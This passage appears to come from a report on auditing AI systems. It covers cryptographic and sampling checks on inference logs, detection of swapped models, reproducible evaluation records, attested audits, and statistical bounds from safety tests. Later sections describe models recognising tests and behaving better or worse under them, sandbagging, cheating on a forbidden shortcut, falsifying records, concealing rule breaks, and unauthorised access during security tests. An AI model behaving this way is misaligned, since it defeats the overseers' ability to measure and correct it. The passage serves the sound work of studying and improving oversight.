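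Comparing the model's internal values takes far fewer tokens. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit compression from two tokens this way. However, a company could write any text it liked, feed it through the right model and save the resulting internal values, so those values would show that the model had processed the text but not that the model had written it.

### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would be expensive, so auditors check a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

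1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,000 random checks have a probability of 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, of finding at least one false record. When the fraction of false records, p, is small, the auditor needs roughly 3/p checks to reach 95%, however many records there are.

The formula assumes that each check is always right. If a check recognises only half the false records it examines, the auditor needs to sample about 6,000 records. False alarms can be a bigger problem. A sample of 3,000 would contain about three false records, but a test that wrongly flags 1% of genuine records would also flag about 30 genuine ones. The auditor would need a more exact test to tell the false records from the genuine ones.

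Sampling is good at detecting repeated false records, but it will usually miss an isolated one. If the Norden payment were the only false record among a million, 3,000 random checks would have a 0.3% chance of including it. In a dispute about that payment, the auditor should check it directly.

The same arithmetic applies to parts of a single computation. Lim and Yong divide a model's run into chunks, commit to the values that pass between them, and prove a few random chunks plus the two that connect to the prompt and the answer. For Llama-2-70B, limited to a context of eight tokens, proving 5 of 163 chunks took 1,259 seconds. If one of the other 161 chunks was false, the three random picks had a 1.9% chance of including it, so an auditor would need 160 independent audits of the same fault for a 95% chance of catching it. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic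 Proofs of Inference* gives up more certainty for speed. It commits to a whole run of a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals only the values along random paths through it.

All sampling fails if the company can influence the selection. Lim and Yong tested a version in which a formula picked the chunks from the company's own commitment. A cheating company could falsify a value, see which chunks the formula picked, and adjust the commitment until the sample missed the false part. With the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. With the 70-billion-weight model, the first attempt would usually succeed. The auditor can prevent this by recording the company's commitment first and only then supplying a fresh random number that determines the sample. The same order is essential when an auditor picks payments from a log.

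### Detecting a swapped model from outside

The payment company may rent its model from a reseller, which could save money by substituting a smaller or more compressed one. Any safety tests the payment company relied on would then have been run on a different model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kimi K2's developer, Moonshot AI, in which some providers' versions of the model were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version in how they used tools.

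In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect a model swap from outside. Earlier work had trained classifiers to tell different models' writing apart with about 98% accuracy. When the substitute was a compressed copy of the same model, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it was didn't help, because a hidden instruction could make it name a different model.

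A statistical comparison of many answers did better when the reseller swapped a large model for every request. When the reseller swapped only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest reseller. In an exact comparison across 100 prompts, no commercial service's output matched that of a local copy of the same model, so a mismatch is poor evidence of a swap.

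The best software method compared log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. Some providers don't disclose them, and a dishonest reseller could recognise test questions and send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method could reliably expose a determined cheat, and recommended trusted execution environments (TEEs).

The shared-seed test has since weakened that conclusion for models with public weights, because it detects compression that text classifiers missed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model, not just whether it diverts any. Both methods need a trustworthy reference to compare against, and for a closed model, only the owner may be able to provide one. A reseller could also pass an outside test by treating the tester's questions differently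 from everyone else's.

*Maverick* lets the customer's computer check the server's matrix multiplications as they happen, using secret random combinations of the model's weights that the customer stores. For Llama 4, these combinations take up 3.3 gigabytes, compared with 400 for the model, and the server does no extra work. A passed check is less useful as evidence for a third party, because anyone who knows the secret combinations could make up false results that pass.

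### Recording first and judging later

Re-execution has the same weakness as every other check on a company's log, which is that an auditor can't rerun a request that the company never recorded. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording at the network cable. The working draft, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concerns agreements between rival states that don't trust each other's chips. It separates capturing evidence from judging it:

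1. Simple devices called network taps copy all traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and hash it. They can't be reprogrammed and don't interpret the content.
2. The other state, acting as verifier, receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of what each part supposedly contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers inside its own building.
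4. The operator, the verifier and a third party each provide one of these computers. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the AI's work and screens it for violations.
5. A verdict leaves the building only if the computers agree, and by default it reveals almost nothing else.

Keeping the recorder this simple makes it hard to attack. The judging software can be as complicated as necessary, and the parties can improve it later, so a cheat would have to hide a violation from the next decade's software as well as today's. The design also guards against a corrupt machine that fakes a successful rerun. The computer performing the rerun receives the inputs but not the output that the operator claimed, so it has no answer to copy. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed computers once the proofs become practical.

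Cankaya requires guards, inspections and monitoring of the building, because the taps would miss any traffic a server sent over an unmonitored cable. Nobody has yet shown how much of a data centre's traffic an auditor could reproduce from its recorded inputs. Missing traffic, or traffic that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed check. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false record, a wrong setting or a fault in the equipment. The draft leaves the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate.

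A payment company could use a much smaller version, with an auditor's recorder on the connection between its assistant and its bank. If the recorder's hashes covered a transfer that the payment check never logged, the company would have to produce the missing traffic or explain why it couldn't.

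## Evaluation records that someone else can reproduce

The payment company also has to show, by testing, how often dangerous advice gets past its safeguards. Suppose that in May it gave the assistant 3,000 questions modelled on customers' requests, with Rule B's classifier switched on, and found no dangerous answers. The company offers this result in its defence. The injured customer's lawyers will want to rerun the test, and whether they can depends on what the company kept.

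### What the record must contain

| Item | What the company should have kept from May | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Hashes of the assistant and the classifier, plus the blocking threshold | The rerun may test a different model |
| System prompt | The full standing instructions | One added sentence can change what the assistant refuses |
| Tools and harness | The program that ran the assistant, and every tool it could use | The assistant may remember less, or be able to do more |
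| Sampling settings | Randomness, seed, length limit and reasoning level | Answers change for no visible reason |
| Test items | All 3,000 questions, in order | Different questions measure something else |
| Grader | The instructions to human graders, or the grading model's version and prompt | Another grader may call different answers dangerous |
| Raw outputs | Every answer, word for word | Nobody can check the grading |
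| Exclusions | Every question or answer left out, with the reason | The company could have dropped its failures |

All this is easy to store, and SimpleAudit, a testing tool described in *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), saves nearly all of it as ordinary data files. Published results often omit much of it. Readers often find that two papers give different scores for the same model on the same benchmark (a standard test) and can't tell why, a frustration that led to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a 28-field form that shows readers which fields the tester left blank. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) marks each of twelve fields in an agent test's records as present, partial or missing.

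The harness and settings can affect a score as much as the model does. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a set of puzzle games with the benchmark's official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move and cut off the oldest part of long histories. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the histories, the score rose to 38.3%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for a newer model. At the same reasoning level, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. Both of Astra's scores are correct, but one would look false if a record gave only the model's name and the score.

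### Rescoring, rerunning and replicating

People use "reproduce" for three different checks. Rescoring means recomputing the result from the stored answers, rerunning means asking the same system the same questions again, and replicating means testing the finding with new questions.

Rescoring should give exactly the same number, and it exposes arithmetic errors. Regrading the answers as well can expose grading errors. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice, reports that its main results reproduce exactly from the stored data, but that new answers will differ because it fixed no random seed. *ShowTellArena* (2026), which compares systems that learn office tasks from demonstrations, acknowledges that its record is weaker. A reader can recompute the totals from its stored rows, but missing files rule out a full rerun or independent regrading. Its scoring also treated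 incomplete attempts inconsistently, excluding some by one system but counting some by another as zero.

A rerun may give a different score even if nobody has been dishonest. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a 95-task test of tool-using agents, all with the same configuration. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If scores follow a bell curve, two such runs will differ by more than 15 points about one time in twenty. Part of the variation came from the grader, a language model that wrote new marking criteria for each run. On that test, a rerun 10 points below the published score would therefore be poor evidence of dishonesty. A company that wants others to be able to check its score should publish the results of several runs.

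*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined the code for 31 safety benchmarks and found that only 39% of the repositories would run without changes. If laboratories repair the code in different ways to rerun a benchmark, they may run slightly different tests.

Replication can show that the May result depended on those particular 3,000 questions, perhaps because the company had tuned its classifier on them. Rescoring and rerunning wouldn't show this. But dangerous answers to new questions don't prove that the May record was false.

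### A score that outsiders could not check

In September 2026, OpenAI published a hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra, or how often the model makes things up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The rate went from 4.2% in the first copy to 2% about three hours later, then back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it meant its corrections to give the best estimate of the performance available to users.

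Outsiders could not find out which figure was right. The benchmark is internal to OpenAI, and Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the accompanying technical document omitted even the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the difference between the two rates is due to chance. It could easily be chance if there were 200 items, with about eight errors and four, but not if there were 20,000, with 840 and 400.

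The same announcement raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later explained that the higher figure came from a reasoning level it doesn't sell, so no customer could have matched it.

Access to the test isn't always enough to reproduce a score either. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI scored GPT-5.1 at 68% on a set of programming tasks, where OpenAI had reported 76.3%. The blog attributes the gap to the harness. In an older case, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% over Epoch AI's 16 runs of a science test, where Anthropic had claimed 65%. Epoch AI suspected different settings but noted that the exact cause is hard to find because testers often don't report their prompt or level of randomness.

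A model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that one open model scored around 80% on that science test through some hosts and below 40% through others. The causes included cut-off answers and lower length limits than the hosts advertised.

### Preserving the system that was tested

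Even a perfect description of the May test is little use if the model no longer exists. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by what the investigator can reach:

| Access | Typical investigator | What the investigator can preserve | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's developer | Weights, training data and settings, all hashed and signed | Tests on the exact model, and the strongest claims about causes |
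| Grey-box | A company using another firm's model | Prompts, logs, tool records, settings and a dated copy of any document store | Reruns of the parts it controls, and a partial explanation |
| Black-box | A regulator or outside expert | Questions, answers, times and the reported version name | Tests of whatever the provider serves now, with low confidence about the past |

If the payment company rents its model, it has grey-box access and should first preserve the evidence that disappears fastest. The full text that the model received, including instructions and retrieved documents, is usually lost after the request unless somebody logs it. A document store lasts longer but changes as staff edit it. Weights and training data are the most durable evidence and often the most revealing, but the provider normally holds them. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, add that investigators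 should look for test procedures and version histories, since a test result means little without the procedure behind it.

A provider can also update a model without announcing it. If that happened between May and 3 June, the company tested a different model from the one that recommended mixing cleaning products. If it happened after 3 June, an expert who reruns the test for the trial will test the wrong model. Models used as graders can change in the same way. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) warns that its grading model runs on an outside service, so the name alone may not identify the model that answers a future request.

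Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, settings and retrieved data that produced it. They consider this an open problem for investigators who can see only inputs and outputs, and they haven't yet tested their overall procedure on a body of real cases. Until providers offer such attestations, a company renting a model could ask it the same few hundred questions every day and save the answers. A sudden shift in the answers would suggest an update, though small changes could go unnoticed.

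### Attestable Audits: a score from a hidden model and hidden questions

Rerunning a test takes both the model and the questions, and their owners may refuse to share them. The developer wants to protect its weights. The auditor wants to keep the questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train the model to pass. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, have both sides load their secrets into a trusted execution environment (TEE):

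1. If the model is too large for the TEE, a first TEE compresses it and attests to the hashes of the full and compressed versions.
2. A fresh TEE creates an encryption key and attests to that key and to its own code. The developer and the auditor check this attestation, then send the model and the test in encrypted form, so that only the TEE can read them.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sealed-off area, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the system. It produces a single overall score.
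4. It hashes the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes the score with an attestation linking it to those hashes. A public log stores both.
5. Another TEE serves the model to customers. It shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match the log, and it attaches to each reply an attestation covering the model, question, answer and score.

Anyone can then confirm that a particular score came from a particular model and set of questions without seeing either. If the auditor later reveals the test, the hash will show whether it is the one the TEE ran. (The paper's pseudocode leaves the score out of the values signed in step 4. This looks like a slip, but an implementer would have to correct it, since otherwise somebody could attach a different score to a genuine attestation.)

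The prototype ran on Nitro Enclaves, the Amazon service that Jin and colleagues also used. It tested Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, summaries of news articles, and chat messages that included attempts to provoke toxic replies.

| | TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
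| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, using a TEE costs about 48 times as much as using a GPU. Their stated figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with ordinary processors. If the payment company's 3,000 answers averaged 256 tokens, the test would take almost five days and cost about $45 in the TEE, compared with about an hour and less than a dollar on the GPU. That cost is trivial for a small model, but the TEE would be too slow for large models or long tests. The researchers expect TEEs that work with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

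The design lets a developer deploy the full model and present the compressed version's score as a good approximation. The hashes prove that the compressed version came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Their scores on the multiple-choice questions differed by 7.5 points, although the two set-ups also allowed different lengths of text. Their toxicity rates were close, at 12 and 13 replies out of 500, but 500 replies are too few to detect a small difference.

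The scheme also depends on the hardware maker. Running the audit on several makers' TEEs would let each party choose which result to trust, but a flaw in any one of them could expose the weights and the questions. Because the questions are hidden, outsiders can't judge whether they were any good and have to rely on the auditor and the regulator, who agree on the test beforehand.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such attestations in court to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. The customer who mixed the cleaning products could use them too, since an attestation linking the dangerous answer to a model with a perfect score would be good evidence that the audit had missed something.

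*Attestable Audit* (2026), a later paper with almost the same name, applies the idea to private source code. An attested program runs tests and code-checking tools, then publishes their verdicts with a hash of the code. The payment company could use it for Rule A to keep the code of its payment check private, but outsiders would then learn only what the tests and tools can detect.

### Cove: more than one audit, more than two parties

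An audit may involve more than two parties with secrets. One firm might hold the model, another the questions and a third the grading software, while a regulator wants only the result. Earlier systems required a separate protocol for each arrangement, and each protocol needed a new argument for why everyone should trust it. *Cove*, a framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead provides attested steps that the parties can combine and reuse across multi-stage audits.

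For example, one attested step could run the questions and pass the encrypted answers to a second step that grades them. The regulator could confirm from the attestations that the second step received exactly what the first produced. Cove's developers describe three uses as combinations of such steps: serving a model with attested capabilities, running a confidential benchmark, and verifying capabilities between two parties. They have released the code and demonstrated the benchmark from start to finish on Intel hardware. The demonstration used software from Phala, whose server an intruder breached in November. Combining steps saves design work, but a weak step makes every result that depends on it less reliable.

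### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that everything about the May record is in order and that all 3,000 answers really were safe. As with sampling records, n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ if the true failure rate is p. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 3,000 tests the bound is 0.1%, which allows up to 10,000 dangerous answers in ten million requests. To lower the bound to one in ten million, the company would need 30 million clean tests.

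The true number of failures could be zero, and 10,000 isn't necessarily likely, but the test can't distinguish zero from several thousand. A lawyer who told a court that the test proved the assistant safe would be greatly overstating the result.

The tests must also be independent. If the company wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the result could be worth little more than 30 tests, for which the bound is about 10%. Asking each question only once misses another risk, because a customer who presses "regenerate" ten times gets ten chances of a bad answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer when somebody repeats it.

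### When the grader misses failures

The bound assumes that the grader detects every dangerous answer. If it detects only a share s of them, a test in which it flags none gives a bound of 3/(sn). The filter in Jin and colleagues' test caught 54% of unsafe messages. A grader with the same detection rate would raise the company's bound from 0.1% to about 0.19%, or about 18,500 dangerous answers in ten million.

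Some graders do much worse. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) studied language models that grade jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. When the prompt framed the request as fiction or put it in the past tense, small grading models that gave one-word verdicts tended to label harmful answers as evasions. This could understate the jailbreaks' success more than twentyfold. With a grader that bad, 3,000 clean results would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 2%. Rerunning the test with the same grader could repeat the mistake, so a reproducible score can still be wrong. The paper recommends publishing how many answers received each label, which takes little extra work, because a label that almost never appears is a warning sign.

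Fixed answer keys can be wrong too. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance checked 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and found 63 wrong keys. For Rule B, the company should have people regrade a random sample of the answers its grader passed, without telling them the grader's verdicts.

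### Selective reporting and plans made in advance

A company that runs many tests can publish only the best result. If the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, a test of 3,000 questions has a 5% chance of showing no failures. Ten such tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one result with no failures. If the company publishes only that result, readers will calculate a bound on the failure rate that deserves less than the 95% confidence they give it.

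Comparisons allow the same kind of selection. ARC Prize's best score for Astra, 99.9%, came from the harness that used OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure spread alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits having made the comparison itself. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. Reuel and Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise a score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often change for ordinary reasons in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to say what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a number.

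Registering a plan before the test makes selection easier to detect. The plan should state the question, the test items or how to draw them, the settings, the grader, the grounds for exclusion and the result that would count as failure. Three recent studies show what this looks like in practice:

- *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) froze the plan and scripts for each analysis before running it, and kept the predictions that failed. In one case it had predicted that at least 10 of 14 models would pass a threshold, and 8 did.
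- *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) fixed the exact requests, their order and a limit of one attempt each. It also disclosed two runs that transport failures had ended, and two trials that it couldn't score.
- *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, excluded GPT-5.2 from one analysis because of its empty outputs. The plan had provided for that exclusion.

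The payment company could hash its plan and have an outsider time-stamp the hash, as with a log. That would prove the plan's date but not that the company hadn't already run the test in private. The company could also register ten plans and disclose only one. An auditor who keeps the questions secret until the test begins prevents the company from rehearsing with them. Attestable Audits requires the auditor to encrypt the questions afresh for each new TEE, which also lets an honest auditor know how many runs there were.

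### When live requests differ from the tests

Even an honest, well-graded and preregistered test measures the failure rate only for requests like the test questions. Live traffic may contain a larger share of difficult requests. If no kind of request is more than w times as common in live traffic as in the test, and the assistant handles each kind the same way in both, the live failure rate is at most w times the test rate. The bound after n tests without a failure then becomes 3w/n. With w = 5 and 3,000 such tests, the live failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 50,000 dangerous answers in ten million.

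If a kind of request never appeared in the test, the results give no useful bound on how often the assistant fails on it. Perhaps nobody thought to include questions about mixing cleaning products. If such questions make up 1% of live requests and the assistant gets 20% of them dangerously wrong, the overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, twice the supposed maximum. Running another million tests of the old kind wouldn't reveal this. People trying to defeat the classifier will look for such gaps.

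The company could instead grade a random sample of June's real conversations, if it kept them. The 3/n bound would then apply to June's traffic without any assumption about w. It would not apply to July's, because customers may ask different things or the provider may have changed the model. Sampling real traffic also helps detect whether the AI system recognises tests and answers the same question differently for customers, a failure that no choice of test questions can rule out.

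## When the AI system behaves differently under test

About 590,000 Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche diesel vehicles sold in the United States contained software that recognised emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and made them less effective in normal driving. The vehicles met the limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but some emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

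The laboratory results were genuine. Anyone who repeated the test would have got the same result, and a hash of the engine software would have matched, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. If the payment company's assistant can recognise a test, its clean score from May could also be authentic, reproducible and attested, but a poor guide to how it behaved on 3 June.

### Volkswagen's second calibration

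The evidence against Volkswagen came from outside the official test. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation measured high nitrogen oxide emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Carsales' *US EPA issues Volkswagen with a warning* (2015) reports that the cars included a 2012 Jetta and a 2013 Passat. These readings didn't prove cheating by themselves, because a faulty part could also cause them. The EPA and its Californian counterpart demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

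The Clean Air Act prohibits such software, known as a defeat device, no matter how well the car scores in the laboratory. A week after issuing Volkswagen its first notice of violation, the EPA announced it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

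Engineers wrote Volkswagen's second calibration, and an inspector with the source code could in principle have found it. An AI model has no separate file of test-day settings. Its behaviour comes from billions of weights, and a difference between test and live behaviour can develop during training without anyone intending it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why ordinary training might produce one. Suppose a system earns an extra reward g by breaking a safety rule, and an imperfect monitor catches it with probability d and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the rule then pays on average when

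g > dP

If breaking a rule earns an extra reward of 1, and a monitor catches 10% of violations and penalises each one it catches by 5, the average penalty per violation is 0.5. That is less than the extra reward, so training favours breaking the rule. If some training sessions look like safety tests and the monitor catches 90% of violations in them, the average penalty there is 4.5. The highest reward then goes to a system that obeys the rule in those sessions and breaks it elsewhere. This is an argument about incentives and doesn't measure how often real training produces such a system.

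A developer can also create a hidden difference on purpose. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's plan to limit how well Claude Fable 5 helped with AI development, using safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic abandoned this approach after researchers criticized it. Unlike Volkswagen, Anthropic had described the safeguards in a public document, and they depended on the subject of the work, not on whether someone was testing the model. But a customer who got a poor answer couldn't have told whether the model was incapable or Anthropic had held it back.

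### How well models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, measured evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a simple human baseline scored 0.92.

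A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models, and in all of them probes could separate test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. However, a probe might be detecting differences in writing style, and the model might not use the information. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that models get predictably better at distinguishing tests as they get larger. If that trend holds, a larger replacement for today's assistant may recognize tests that the current one does not.

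Models also mention tests without being asked. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The share of safety tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share of ability tests that it identified as safety tests stayed at zero.

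Newer models mention tests often enough to affect evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model states significantly more often than earlier models did that it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's alignment (whether it follows its developers' intentions) because the model had so often stated that it was in a test.

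Anthropic also looks for awareness of testing that a model doesn't state. An AI investigator examines readings of the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a second AI system judges whether awareness of testing shaped a substantive choice. It judged that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. This is a serious gap because people relying on the audit have reason to doubt its score but can't correct it.

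### How behaviour changes

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a result close to the Volkswagen case. The test used a task designed to tempt a model into taking a forbidden shortcut, with or without an opening line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 53% instead of 57%. An auditor who announced the test would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The result covers a single task, and the author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

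Researchers have also tried to suppress a model's awareness of being tested through steering, which means finding a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and subtracting it while the model runs. A 2026 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites evidence from Anthropic that Claude Opus misbehaved more often after such steering. In Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested before the Mythos 5 series, suppression increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that work. Across six kinds of steering, more test awareness generally went with more misbehaviour, the opposite of what one would expect if the model behaved well because it knew it was being tested. Six data points are too few to settle the matter, and steering may also disturb other behaviour.

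A model can also behave worse when it recognises that a scenario is artificial. Google DeepMind's team ran Gemini through three public sets of scenarios. One set of 400 runs included a clinic that had to complete its patient records before an audit, to test whether Gemini would make up missing data. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly treated the scenario as artificial. It behaved better when it took the scenario for a safety test or a trap, and worse when it took it for a puzzle or a role-play. In one run it described the situation in its reasoning as "a classic AI ethics test" but still falsified the data. The researchers caution that they haven't shown that these interpretations caused the behaviour. Still, test scores could overstate misconduct in live use as well as understate it.

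The opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test, has already caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it online.

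### What a clean score is worth

Suppose the assistant recognises a share r of test questions as tests, and mistakes a share f of real questions for tests. Suppose too that it never gives dangerous advice when it thinks it is in a test, and otherwise does so at the same rate everywhere. Then

live failure rate = test failure rate × (1 − f) / (1 − r)

Suppose an AI system answers safely whenever it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real questions for tests, its rate of dangerous answers is nine times higher in real use than in testing. The 3/n bound from the company's 3,000 clean answers then rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, or up to 90,000 dangerous answers in ten million. If the system recognises every test, clean answers give no bound on the rate in real use, however many there are.

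The company can't measure r by counting how often the assistant mentions a test, because the assistant may recognise a test without saying so. The formula also assumes that an assistant always behaves well when it recognises a test, and Gemini is a counterexample. The formula is useful for showing how quickly a small doubt grows. Raising r from 90% to 99% raises the multiplier from 9 to 90.

### Sandbagging

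A system might also sandbag, or deliberately perform below its ability. This matters when a company uses a poor score to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose the payment company put the assistant on the same network as its banking software because the assistant had failed a hacking test. If the assistant failed deliberately, the company left out a safeguard it needed.

OpenAI's tests included a question-and-answer task in which the model learned that a high score would stop its release. The share of runs in which o3 took a misaligned action on this task rose from 1.7% at the end of its ability training to 10.8% in the finished product. In another version of the task, a low score would stop release. Over the earlier stage of training, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the version that gave the model a reason to fail. Auditors could run the same questions under both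 incentives and compare the scores. If a system scored lower when a high score would stop its release, that would suggest it was withholding effort. Equal scores would be weaker evidence that it was not, because the system might not believe either story.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is much harder to detect when someone has trained a model to hide its ability well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team produced a mixture of honest and sandbagging models, and a second team tried to tell them apart. To win, the second team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was, with evidence that a referee could follow. It couldn't reliably distinguish them. Tests that looked only at answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Further training, even on a single correct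 demonstration, recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A jump in score after training is therefore poor proof that a model had been sandbagging, but it is still useful for safety decisions because it shows what the model can do, whatever the reason for the lower score.

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 both report that monitoring of the models' internal use found no sandbagging. These findings are good evidence against frequent, clumsy sandbagging but much weaker evidence against skilled sandbagging, which looks like ordinary inability. Anthropic partly concedes this in its *Risk Report* (2026), which lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities and more evaluation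 awareness than the company believes.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal misconduct that the answer hides. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent based on an official tutorial, in which Gemini 3 received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model identified the rule it had to follow and recognized that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and concealed this from the user, and it discussed the concealment in its reasoning. In a reply to readers, the researchers accept that excerpts of reasoning can be "slippery evidence" on their own.

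Training can make such a record less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). This was a small run that contributed to no released model. Over the run:

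- words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent
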